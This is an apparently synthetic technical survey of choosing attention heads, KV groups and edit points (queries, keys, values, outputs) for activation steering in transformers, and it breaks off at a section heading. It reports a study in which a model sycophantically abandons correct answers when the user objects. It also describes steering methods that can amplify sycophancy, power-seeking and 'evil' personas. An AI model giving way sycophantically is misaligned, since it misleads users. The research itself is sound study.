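# Choosing attention heads and key-value groups as intervention sites in transformers

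## Attention heads, key-value groups and intervention sites

Activation editing, also called activation steering, can alter how a large language model behaves without retraining it, by changing the numbers that the model computes while it runs. Nearly all such models are transformers, neural networks that split text into word-pieces called tokens, pass them through a stack of layers and predict the next token. Each layer contains dozens of attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An edit can target a few heads instead of a whole layer, but choosing them is difficult. In most recent models, groups of heads share some of their parts, so an edit to a shared part affects every head in the group.

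### From the residual stream to a head output

At each token position, the model maintains a running vector called the residual stream. In Meta's open Llama 3 8B model, which has eight billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 entries (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back twice, once through its attention heads and once through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) treats the heads of a layer as independent additions to the stream, which makes it sensible to edit a single head.

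Apart from normalisation and positional encoding, query head i operates in four steps at the last token of a prompt, position T.

1. The head multiplies the residual vector x_T by its query matrix to get a query, q_i = W_Q,i x_T. Key and value matrices do the same at every position t up to T, giving keys k_i(t) = W_K,i x_t and values v_i(t) = W_V,i x_t. *RefineKV* (2026), a paper on compressing stored keys and values, gives the length d of these vectors as 128 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a similar model from Alibaba.
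2. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by √d, gives one raw score per position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1: a_i(t) = exp(q_i · k_i(t)/√d) / Σ_s exp(q_i · k_i(s)/√d). These weights are the head's attention pattern.
3. The head output is the weighted sum of the values, o_i = Σ_t a_i(t) v_i(t).
4. The layer's output projection, W_O, brings the outputs of all heads back to the width of the residual stream. Head i has its own slice of that matrix, W_O,i, and adds W_O,i o_i to the stream.

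Loosely, the query and keys determine where a head takes information from, and the values determine what it takes. Go and Park (2026) point out in *PeekKV* that a layer's attention output is exactly the sum of W_O,i o_i over its heads. One can therefore change a single head's output without changing the other heads in that layer, though later layers will receive a different residual stream.

### Shared keys and values

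In standard multi-head attention (MHA), every query head has its own key and value matrices. This makes text generation memory-intensive. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change between steps, so the software stores them in a KV cache and reloads the whole cache for each new token. An MHA version of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and 32 heads, would store 262,144 numbers per token of context. At two bytes per number, a context of 128,000 tokens would fill about 67 gigabytes.

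Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, introduced grouped-query attention to cut that load. Multi-query attention, an earlier remedy, keeps a single KV head (one set of key and value projections) for a whole layer, which is fast but can reduce quality and make training unstable. Grouped-query attention (GQA) divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one KV head. Ainslie and colleagues tested it by converting Google's T5-XXL, a trained multi-head attention (MHA) model. They averaged the key and value matrices within each group and continued training for 5% of the original steps. The MHA model averaged 47.2 over summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks and took 1.51 seconds per sample. With eight groups, the model averaged 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds, compared with 46.6 and 0.24 seconds for a single KV head. The test was limited because T5 has a separate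 encoder, unlike today's chat models, and because Rouge, the measure used for summaries, is flawed, as Ainslie and colleagues acknowledge.

Model builders adopted GQA anyway, at first only where memory was tightest. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used GQA for the 34B and 70B models and kept MHA for the smaller ones. Llama 3 has eight KV heads per layer at every size. *Weight Patching* (2026), which edits weights instead of activations, notes that slicing the weights by head is more direct in Llama-2-13B than in Llama-3.1-8B because Llama-2-13B has equal numbers of query and KV heads. Alibaba moved from MHA to GQA with the models in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), and Go and Park count Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen among the many open-weight families that now use GQA. Descriptions of Llama 3 as a "dense" transformer mean that it is not a mixture of experts, and have no bearing on how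 its heads share keys.

If a layer has H query heads and H_KV KV heads, the group size is r = H / H_KV. Counting from zero, query head i uses KV head g = floor(i/r), so k_i and v_i in the formulas above become k_g and v_g, and the rest is unchanged. Each query head still has its own query, attention pattern and slice of W_O. An edit to a head output therefore stays within one query head, whereas an edit to a key or value affects all r query heads in the KV group.

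*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) traces the personas that a model adopts, such as humorous, sycophantic or evil, largely to heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. The layer has 28 query heads, so the paper's numbering must start at 1. In the formula, which counts from 0, these are heads 2, 4 and 27. With r = 7, heads 2 and 4 read KV head 0, and head 27 reads KV head 3. Editing the stored values of those two KV heads to influence the three query heads would therefore affect 14 query heads.

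Notation, like numbering, can mislead readers who compare papers. Ainslie and colleagues write GQA-8 for eight groups, while *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses G for the number of query heads in a group.

### How many sites there are

A model's configuration file gives the number of layers, query heads per layer and KV heads per layer. Multiplying the number of layers by the heads per layer gives the model's total for each type of head. Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf / config.json*, for instance, lists 32 for all three values. The table also includes figures for Llama 3 from Meta's paper, Qwen2.5 from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and Qwen3 from *BOSCH* (2026), a paper on selecting heads for short-range attention.

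| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | KV heads per layer | Group size r | Query heads in all | KV heads in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 32 | 32 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 5,120 | 640 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 128 | 8 | 16 | 16,128 | 1,008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28 | 4 | 7 | 784 | 112 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 1,152 | 288 |
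| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 1,536 | 192 |

Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of query heads, but Llama-3.1-8B has a quarter as many KV heads. Llama-3.1-405B has nearly sixteen times as many query heads as Llama-2-7B and slightly fewer KV heads. Each KV head in a large GQA model therefore serves many query heads, so editing keys or values is a rather coarse intervention. There are also more possible sites than these totals suggest, because a site includes the kind of activation and the token positions as well as the layer and the head.

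### The basic operations

Work on intervention sites usually begins with a contrast dataset, which consists of two sets of inputs that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the behaviour of interest. For each persona, Izawa and colleagues combined five pairs of system prompts with 20 questions to get 200 samples. One prompt in each pair induced the trait and the other suppressed it. Li and colleagues split TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, into 5,918 question-answer pairs labelled true or false.

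Subtracting an activation's mean over the neutral set from its mean over the target set gives a difference-of-means steering vector, v = mean(target) − mean(neutral). Steering adds this vector during generation, so an activation h becomes h + αv, where α is the intervention strength. A negative α suppresses the trait. Values of α are not directly comparable between papers because Izawa and colleagues apply α to the raw difference vector, while Li and colleagues apply it to a direction multiplied by the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction.

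A probe is a small classifier that predicts the label from an activation, typically by logistic regression. For the output o_i of head i, this is p = sigmoid(w · o_i + b). High accuracy on held-out examples means that the activation contains information about the label, but not necessarily that the model uses it. The remaining operations test whether it does by intervening on activations. Ablation replaces an activation with zero or an average to find out what the model can no longer do. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, inserts an activation from one run into the other and measures how much the output changes. Because this takes a separate run for every site, attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results for all heads at once.

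### Why select sites at all

Adding a steering vector to the whole residual stream is simpler than choosing individual heads, and many people do it, but it also changes other things. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studies models that drop a correct answer when the user doubts it. For example, a model correctly answers that the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to the Stegosaurus, but when the user writes "are you sure?", it apologises and switches to the Stegosaurus. Llama 3.2 3B gave way like this on 51.7% of the questions it had first answered correctly.

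Genadi and colleagues trained probes at several places in the model and pushed activations away from the sycophantic direction. Editing selected heads lowered the sycophancy rate to 25.0%, while editing the residual stream lowered it only to 44.2%, which was no better than the 42.7% from adding random directions to the heads. In Google's Gemma-3, editing heads lowered the rate much less, from 40.7% to 34.4%, and editing the residual stream left it at 41.2%. Steering four MLP layers of Llama 3.2 at once also reduced accuracy on the first answer, before the user had objected, from 51.8% to 41.5%. Steering several layers often produced repetitive or incoherent text.

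*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that text becomes repetitive or nonsensical as hidden-state steering gets stronger. Izawa and colleagues suggest that this happens because the residual stream mixes the outputs of all earlier layers, so a difference vector taken from it includes much that is unrelated to the target trait, and steering amplifies that too. Their comparison is consistent with this hypothesis. They scored each edit by how much of the trait it could produce or remove while the text stayed coherent, and their three heads scored higher than the broader sites in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 on Llama-3.1-8B. In the three exceptions on Llama, which all involved amplifying safety-related traits such as sycophancy, the heads came second.

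Choosing which heads to edit can reduce side effects without making the edit stronger. Zeng and colleagues rescale cached values so that a system prompt prevails over a conflicting user request. Editing every head gave slightly higher compliance than editing only the chosen heads (83.9% against 83.5% in one setting), but it raised the rate of degenerate, looping output from 0.02% to a still rare 0.29%. Editing a random half of the heads gave 58.6% compliance and 0.35% looping output, so the benefit came from the choice of heads rather than from editing fewer of them.

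### The decisions a practitioner makes

Someone who has chosen a behaviour and has a contrast dataset must still make several choices that depend on one another, including what to edit. Li and colleagues shift head outputs, and Zeng and colleagues rescale values. Queries and keys can also be edited.

There are about 178 million ways to pick three heads out of 1,024, so methods generally score each head separately and choose the highest-scoring ones, assuming that the best individual heads also make the best set. Li and colleagues rank heads by probe accuracy. Izawa and colleagues measure how well each head's contribution to a persona vector aligns with the vector for the whole attention layer. Zeng and colleagues compute how much each head adds directly to the next token's score.

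In an MHA model, the unit to select is the head. In a GQA model, a practitioner may rank query heads and then find that the chosen edit works only on whole KV groups. For example, *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) maps each selected query head to its KV head and counts the distinct KV heads.

Methods also differ in which layers they search. Li and colleagues rank the heads of all layers in one list, whereas Izawa and colleagues first find the layer where the persona appears and search only there. Researchers mostly choose the number of sites and the intervention strength by trial and error. Li and colleagues say they have no theoretical argument for the best values of either, and they find them with a sweep.

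Measuring the target behaviour is not enough to evaluate an intervention. Li and colleagues multiply truthfulness by informativeness, because a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would otherwise score very well. Standard benchmarks can also miss serious damage. In the experiments of Izawa and colleagues, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at intervention strengths where the text had already become incoherent. A control with random heads or random directions, like those of Zeng and Genadi and their colleagues, takes relatively little effort, and without one it is hard to know whether the choice of site mattered.

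## Deciding what to edit: queries, keys, values or head outputs

A steering vector can be added to an attention head's query, keys, values or output. Adding the same vector to every value often has exactly the same effect as adding it to the output, and adding the same vector to every key can have no effect at all. When several query heads share a KV head, edits to its keys or values are coarser because they apply to all of those query heads.

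### Head outputs and the layer bias

Inference-Time Intervention, the method of Li and colleagues, adds a fixed vector αu_i to the output o_i of every selected head, just before the output projection. If S is the set of selected heads in a layer, the layer's attention output changes from Σ_i W_O,i o_i to Σ_i W_O,i o_i + b, where

b = α Σ_{i in S} W_O,i u_i.

Adding fixed vectors to any number of heads in a layer adds one constant vector, b, to the residual stream, whatever the prompt or token. A developer can compute b once, store it as a bias term of the output projection and run the model as usual. For the three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B that Izawa and colleagues chose, b is a list of 3,584 numbers.

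Selecting heads therefore only limits which vectors b can be. In Llama-3.1-8B, each slice W_O,i maps 128 numbers to 4,096, so one head can produce vectors from a subspace of at most 128 dimensions, and three heads from one of at most 384. Editing all 32 heads can produce any vector if W_O is invertible. The limit may still be useful because most possible vectors are bad edits. However, a residual-stream edit could copy any head-output edit exactly if someone knew which vector to add.

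A bias is equivalent to a head edit only when the edit adds a fixed vector. Ablating a head or rescaling its output changes the stream by an amount that depends on the current token, which no bias can reproduce. A bias also acts at every position, so an edit that begins at the last prompt token needs a bias that switches on there. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) note in *DISCO*, a paper on steering queries and values, that Gemma 2 normalises the attention output again before adding it to the stream. The bias still reproduces the head edit, but the resulting change to the stream is no longer constant.

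### Keys before and after rotation

Suppose someone adds the same vector c to every key that a head reads. The raw score of token t becomes

q · (k(t) + c)/√d = q · k(t)/√d + q · c/√d.

The extra term is the same for every token. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the term cancels and the attention weights don't change. Torop and colleagues prove this and conclude that steering the keys is not useful. But their derivation leaves out rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use and which matters a good deal here.

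RoPE encodes token positions by rotating queries and keys. It splits each vector into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. If R_t is the rotation at position t, the score of token t for a query at position T is q · R_{t−T} k(t)/√d, which depends on the distance between the two tokens but not on their absolute positions.

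A vector c added to every key after rotation still cancels in the softmax. If c is added before rotation, it does not cancel, because RoPE turns it by a different angle at each position and the extra term becomes q · R_{t−T} c/√d. The edit then favours some distances over others, regardless of the tokens there. The size of this effect depends on which dimension pairs c occupies. *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives* (Huang, Chlon and colleagues, 2026) lists the angles for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A shift of 16 tokens turns the fastest pair by 16 radians, but no pair in the slowest third by more than 0.0015 radians. In a short prompt, a vector confined to the slow pairs would therefore nearly cancel, unlike one in the fast pairs.

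The cancellation also fails if the edit misses some tokens. Adding c to the rotated keys of one passage multiplies the odds of attending to each of its tokens, relative to any token outside it, by exp(q · c/√d). This raises or lowers the passage's total attention without changing how that attention is divided among its tokens.

*Knowledge Packs* (2026), a paper on supplying a model with facts through its KV cache, reports that steering cached keys as well as values at a strength of 1 reduced coherence to 27%. Steering the values alone worked on two models with no loss of coherence. Adding the same vector to every cached key would have had no effect, so the key edits presumably differed from token to token.

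### Queries and values

Adding αu to a query changes the scores by different amounts, because each key aligns with u to a different degree. For any two tokens s and t, the ratio of their attention weights becomes

a′(s)/a′(t) = a(s)/a(t) × exp(α u · (k(s) − k(t))/√d).

The query edit moves attention towards tokens whose keys point along u and away from the others. Because a query edit adds no content, it can only change how much the head takes from each token already in the context.

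The formula holds whether the steering vector is added before or after rotation, as long as k is the rotated key and u is the vector as it is after rotation, but the two edits have different effects. A vector added before rotation rotates with the query, so its match with a key depends on the distance between the two tokens, as it does for the model's own queries. If the vector is added afterwards, it stays fixed while the keys rotate, and its effect depends on the key token's absolute position in the text. Averaging rotated queries from prompts of different lengths would also blur the steering vector, so editing before rotation seems more natural.

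Values are simpler. The weights a(t) sum to 1, so adding αu to every value gives

Σ_t a(t)(v(t) + αu) = o + αu.

Adding a vector αu to the value of every token that a head reads adds αu to the head output. RoPE does not rotate values, so there is no choice to make between editing before and after rotation. Editing only the values of newly generated tokens adds αu multiplied by those tokens' share of the attention, which may be small at first. Zeng and colleagues multiply cached values instead of adding a vector, and the effect also varies with the attention weights.

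In an MHA model, then, adding a fixed vector to a head's values is the same as adding it to the head's output, and both amount to a layer bias. In a GQA model they come apart, because a vector added to the values of KV head g reaches the whole group, and each of the r query heads passes it through its own slice of W_O. The layer's attention output changes by

α (Σ_{i in group g} W_O,i) u.

The sum in brackets is a single matrix whose parts can't be adjusted separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, value edits to all eight KV heads of a layer can produce vectors in a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions, whereas head-output edits can cover all 4,096. A head-output edit can add any constant vector that a value edit can. If an implementation first copies the shared values to each query head, editing one copy alone is equivalent to a head-output edit.

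### A KV group in numbers

A toy group with r = 4 illustrates the difference. Each query, key and value is a single number, the residual stream has two entries, and there is no rotation. The context has two tokens, A and B, with keys 1 and 0 and values 4 and 0. The four queries are ln 3, 0, −ln 3 and ln 3, so the heads' attention weights on A are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, and their outputs are 3, 2, 1 and 3. Their slices of W_O are (2, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The group therefore adds 3(2, 0) + 2(0, 1) + 1(−1, 0) + 3(0, −1) = (5, −1) to the stream.

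| Edit | Head outputs | Added to the stream | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1, 3 | (5, −1) | – |
| Add 1 to the first head's output | 4, 2, 1, 3 | (7, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Add 1 to both values | 4, 3, 2, 4 | (6, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Add ln 3 to the first head's query | 3.6, 2, 1, 3 | (6.2, −1) | (1.2, 0) |
| Add 1 to both keys | 3, 2, 1, 3 | (5, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Add 1 to A's key only | 3.6, 2, 0.4, 3.6 | (6.8, −1.6) | (1.8, −0.6) |

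Editing the shared values to get the first head's contribution of (2, 0) would produce only half of it, because the third head writes the same number into the stream with the opposite sign. The second and fourth heads cancel each other here, but in a real model such cancellation would rarely be exact, and the other heads would leave side effects in unintended directions. The edit to A's key changes attention unevenly because the heads' queries differ. The first and fourth heads attend more to A, the third attends less, and the second does not change.

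### Steering queries and values separately

Torop and colleagues tested these edit points on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both of which use GQA. Using difference-of-means vectors for truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, they compared steering the queries, the values or both with steering seven other places in the network. The corrigibility questions came from a subset that targets answers less in line with the usual standards of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so the behaviour is hard to promote in a model trained to those standards. GPT-4o rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 1 to 4. For every behaviour except truthfulness, they capped the steering strength at the point where 3% of validation responses became ungrammatical or incoherent.

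The table gives some of the scores, and higher scores mean stronger steering. The open-ended TruthfulQA score is the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

| Edit point | Corrigibility, Llama | Corrigibility, Gemma | TruthfulQA multiple choice, Llama | TruthfulQA open-ended, Llama | TruthfulQA open-ended, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 1.56 | 72.0 | 46.1 | 67.5 |
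| Layer output | 2.78 | 2.45 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| Head outputs | 2.59 | 1.87 | 78.6 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| Attention input | 2.99 | 3.03 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 90.5 |
| Queries | 3.29 | 2.66 | 84.4 | 65.8 | 75.7 |
| Values | 2.93 | 3.17 | 79.0 | 83.1 | 82.7 |
| Queries and values | 3.49 | 3.61 | 84.4 | 80.7 | 86.4 |

One of the three query and value methods came first in 13 of 16 comparisons, though including three such methods raised the chance that one of them would. Query steering did well on multiple choice and poorly on open-ended questions. Torop and colleagues suggest that this is because a multiple-choice prompt already contains the right answer, so the model only has to attend to it. This explanation is consistent with the attention equation, where changing a head's query changes how it weights the values but not the values themselves.

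The gap between value steering and head-output steering is more puzzling. Both add a constant to the layer, so the insertion point cannot explain the gap. However, the two methods rank heads differently and use different vectors. Value steering takes its vector from the values of the final token, while head-output steering uses an attention-weighted average over the whole text. Value steering may start from better vectors, since Torop and colleagues found that simple classifiers reached high accuracy in a larger share of the query and value spaces than of the head outputs, on all four datasets and in both models.

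Torop and colleagues' strongest baseline was the attention input, the normalised residual vector from which a layer computes its queries, keys and values. A vector added there changes all three at once. They show that this is equivalent to steering every query and value in the layer with one common strength, and they argue that separate strengths work better because queries can be steered more strongly. Text degraded only at query strengths three to eight times as large as the limits for the values or the attention input, so a common strength keeps the queries well below their own limit.

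However, the equivalence relies on the key part cancelling. In Llama and Gemma, an edit to the attention input reaches the keys before rotation, so it also includes a key edit that depends on distance. Torop and colleagues' method drops this key edit. They say that their arguments extend to RoPE with minor modifications, but this equivalence would hold only approximately. Some of the difference between the two methods could come from the missing key edit and not from the separate strengths.

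### Rerouted attention and lost capability

Steering scores are a poor guide to what else an edit breaks. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, reran query steering on Llama-3.1-8B and got much the same steering scores as Torop and colleagues, but they also tested the steered model on unrelated tasks. Steering lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.2% to 22.5%, and on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 66.3% to 34.2%. In one example, the steered model's output wrongly stated that the prompt did not give the price of a pizza.

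Luo and colleagues attribute the damage from query steering to rerouted attention. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. Query steering often moved attention from these focus tokens to the rest, and did so more as the steering strength increased. A query edit can act only by rerouting attention, so blocking all rerouting would also block the steering. When they removed from the steering vector the directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variation between keys, the damage went away, but so did most of the steering.

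Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), blocks only the harmful part. It runs the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and collects the differences k(s) − k(t) between focus tokens s and other tokens t. For each head, it finds enough of the main directions of these differences to cover 90% of their total squared length, then removes those directions from the steering vector. By the ratio formula above, the remaining vector hardly shifts the balance between focus tokens and the rest, but it can still move attention among the focus tokens. SKOP does this only for the 20% of heads whose steering vectors line up most with the harmful directions. The query heads of a KV group share their keys but attend to different tokens, so each head can have its own correction.

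| Edit on Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA open-ended | Corrigibility | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 1.94 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Layer output | 76.8 | 2.79 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Head outputs | 66.8 | 2.60 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| Attention input | 81.6 | 3.01 | 15.8 | 10.2 |
| Queries | 66.1 | 3.22 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| Queries with SKOP | 65.9 | 3.19 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and most of the model's capability. A further test on the high-risk heads supports the explanation, because the component SKOP removes caused most of the damage and the component it keeps produced most of the steering effect. SKOP also did better than plain query steering on long texts. When a fact was hidden in 16,000 tokens of distracting text, the model retrieved it 97.8% of the time without steering, 88.2% with SKOP and 72.6% with plain query steering.

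The losses in the other rows probably overstate how much capability a model loses under typical steering. Luo and colleagues steered all layers and all heads with every method that allowed it, chose the strength that gave the best steering score, and only then measured capability. Someone using Inference-Time Intervention would normally edit a few heads and stop at a lower strength. Rerouting attention cannot be the direct cause of every loss in the table. A fixed head-output edit leaves the attention weights in its own layer unchanged and can alter only those in later layers, yet it lowered the GSM8K score about as much as query steering did.

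### Replacing cached keys and values

Fixed vectors are a special case. Activation patching inserts different keys and values at different tokens, so neither the key result nor the value result applies, and the two kinds of edit begin to interact. Suppose that an edit changes the weights from a(t) to a′(t) and also adds ε(t) to each value. Testing the two changes separately and adding up their effects on the head output misses the term

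Σ_t (a′(t) − a(t)) ε(t),

because an altered value counts for more when its token also gains attention. If ε is the same for every token, the term is zero, since both sets of weights sum to 1. Fixed query and value vectors therefore do not interact within a head, but edits to selected tokens generally do.

Huang and colleagues measured the interaction in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. One task listed eight entities labelled A or B and asked for one entity's label. The other asked for the sentiment of a film review after eight labelled examples. For each prompt, they made a partner prompt with the labels flipped. They replaced the cached keys, values or both with those from the partner prompt, for one record or example at a time and in one layer, and recorded the change in the model's preference for A over B. Including two further runs at reduced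 strength, they made 5,120 interventions.

In layer 21 of the larger model, on the entity task, replacing keys and values together moved the preference by 0.099 logits on average. The interaction, calculated from the three separate replacements, averaged 0.116. This is larger than the joint effect, which is possible because the parts can have opposite signs. Adding the separate key and value effects gave a prediction that was off by 0.108, worse than predicting no change. Including the interaction reduced the error to 0.008. In layer 14, the interaction averaged only 0.003, compared with a joint effect of 0.008.

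A practitioner who ranks keys and values separately could therefore misjudge the effect of changing both, at least in late layers. The experiment does not show which KV group matters, because every replacement changed both KV heads in the layer. It also included only two small models from one family.

### Adapting the projection matrices

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) argue against fixed vectors in *MetaSteer* because a single vector pushes every input in the same direction, while the right push may depend on the context. Their method instead changes the matrices that produce the activations. It adds a low-rank adapter, the product of two thin trainable matrices, to the query, key, value and output projections of every layer.

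An adapter changes each key by an amount that depends on the token, because the model multiplies the adapter by x_t, so the key changes do not cancel, even after rotation. The score of each token pair gains three dot products: the old query with the key change, the query change with the old key, and the query change with the key change. Jafari and colleagues point out that in a GQA model, one update to a shared key projection alters the attention patterns of all the query heads in the group, each through its own query.

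They trained one set of adapters per model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses for thousands of concepts, then tested it on unseen concepts. On AxBench, which tests whether a model can work a given concept into a fluent and relevant answer, their method scored 1.55 out of 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.32 for prompting, the best baseline. On a benchmark of personality traits, it scored 4.93, slightly below the best prompt's 4.95. They also report 2% better general performance than SKOP on the same Llama model, and a steering score 0.6 points higher.

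MMLU scores changed by at most about half a point in the six main models. The adapted models were answering ordinary questions, so these scores probably don't show what happens while a concept is active. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, ordinary adapter training for the steering tasks was itself harmful, reducing GSM8K accuracy to 29.0%.

Fixed edits are still more useful than trained adapters for finding which heads or KV groups are responsible for a behaviour. The argument against fixed vectors seems sound within its scope, but the alternative needs training, and putting adapters in every layer doesn't involve choosing heads.

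### Edit points compared

The table describes attention weights in the edited layer only, because any edit that reaches the residual stream can alter attention in later layers. The compute estimates come from counting operations and exclude the work of finding the vectors.

| Edit point | Smallest unit in MHA | Smallest unit in GQA | Effect on attention weights | Runtime cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
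| Fixed vector on head output | One query head | One query head | None | None beyond a bias in the output projection |
| Fixed vector on query | One query head | One query head | Moves attention towards matching keys | None beyond a query bias if added before rotation; otherwise one addition per edited head and token |
| Same vector on every key, after rotation | One head | KV group of r query heads | None, because it cancels | One addition per key, to no purpose |
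| Same vector on every key, before rotation | One head | KV group of r query heads | Favours some distances over others | None beyond a key bias |
| Same vector on every value | One head | KV group of r query heads | None | None beyond a value bias |
| New keys for chosen tokens | One head | KV group of r query heads | Moves attention differently in each query head | One write per edited key, plus a second run if the keys come from another prompt |
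| New values for chosen tokens | One head | KV group of r query heads | None | One write per edited value, plus a second run if the values come from another prompt |
| Adapter on query or output projection | One query head | One query head | Query: depends on context; output: none | None once merged into the weights |
| Adapter on key or value projection | One head | KV group of r query heads | Key: depends on context; value: none | None once merged into the weights |

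## Ranking heads by the information in their outputs

The least compute-intensive way to rank heads is to record their outputs on a contrast dataset and score those outputs. One pass over the data covers every head. Some methods score a head by how well a classifier can predict the behaviour from its output. Others measure how closely the output aligns with words or directions associated with the behaviour. None of these scores measures the effect of changing a head, so choosing edit sites this way assumes that heads which carry information about a behaviour also control it.

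### One linear probe per head

Li and colleagues introduced Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) in 2023, and later methods followed its pattern. They recorded the output of all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B at the last token of each TruthfulQA question-answer pair. They then trained one logistic-regression probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on the remaining fifth.

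Many heads in every layer scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The best head, the 18th in layer 14, reached 83.3%, and most of the strong heads were in early and middle layers. A probe trained on the outputs of all heads together reached only 84.4%, so the other heads seem to add little information to what the best one contains.

ITI shifts each of the top 48 heads along μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between its mean activations for true and false answers, rather than along the direction its probe learned. If the two classes have the same covariance Σ, the best linear probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which favours directions in which activations vary little. On truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, the unedited model scored 30.5%, compared with 31.2% for random directions, 34.8% for probe directions and 42.3% for differences of means. A high rank therefore shows that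 a head's activations for true and false answers are separable along a direction that is itself a rather weak steering vector.

Choosing whole heads helped. Shifting every head gave 35.4%. Choosing the same number of individual activation entries by probe weight gave 39.2%, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Neither comparison shows whether 48 random heads would have done as well.

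*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network and averaged activations over several tokens. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA rose to 50.2%, compared with 36.4% for ITI. Without the improved probe, it rose to 43.0%. The new probes also indicated that information about truth was spread over many more heads than linear probes had suggested. Larger probe networks did worse, probably because they overfitted the roughly 800 training samples.

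### REAL: learned codes and likelihood ratios

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *REAL* that a head's output mixes features of many behaviours, so a linear probe can miss heads that matter. For each head, they train a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it.

1. An encoder compresses the head's output at the last token to half its length, typically from 128 numbers to 64, and splits the result into eight segments.
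2. It replaces each segment with the nearest of 32 learned vectors. The head's output is now a sequence of eight codes, each between 1 and 32.
3. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. It also pulls together the codes of examples with the same label and pushes apart those of examples with different labels.
4. Two small recurrent networks learn which code sequences are likely, one from truthful answers and one from untruthful answers. These are the two priors, p₊ and p₋.
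5. Each validation example x gets the score r(x) = log p₊(x) − log p₋(x), which is high if its codes look more like those of truthful answers.
6. The head's own score is the AUC, the probability that a random truthful answer has a higher r than a random untruthful one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Zhan and colleagues then steer the 48 highest-scoring heads with ordinary difference-of-means vectors, as in ITI, and edit higher-scoring heads more strongly. Training takes about 50 seconds and 758 megabytes of GPU memory per head, so scoring all 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B one after another would take almost 11 hours, though parallel training would shorten this.

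In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Zhan and colleagues report "minimal overlap" between REAL's top 48 heads and ITI's. They don't give a count, but two random sets of 48 heads would share about three. Both methods are used to find information about truth in the same kind of activations from the same benchmark, so either their scores measure quite different things or at least one score is mostly noise.

Steering worked better with REAL's heads than with ITI's. Multiple-choice accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 40.2% without steering, 24.5% with ITI and 44.4% with REAL. REAL's gain over no steering was therefore 4.2 points. The 81.5% improvement that Zhan and colleagues report is relative to ITI, which had made the model much worse. In Llama-2-7B-chat, ITI raised accuracy from 28.5% to 32.8%, and REAL raised it to 37.0%. Editing REAL's heads with equal strength gave 36.9%, so the advantage there came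 almost entirely from the choice of heads. On MQuAKE, a set of multi-step factual questions, the same heads raised exact-match accuracy from 21.0% to 36.4%, compared with 30.4% for ITI.

It is less clear why the method works. In a two-dimensional plot of the best head's raw activations in Llama-2-7B, truthful and untruthful answers overlap almost completely, and they separate only after the autoencoder processes them. But the steering vector is the difference between the means of the raw activations. A nonlinear score may well find heads that a linear probe misses, but this does not explain why a linear edit would work on them. The means may differ in the full 128 dimensions even though the plot does not show it.

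### Matching a head's output to a word list

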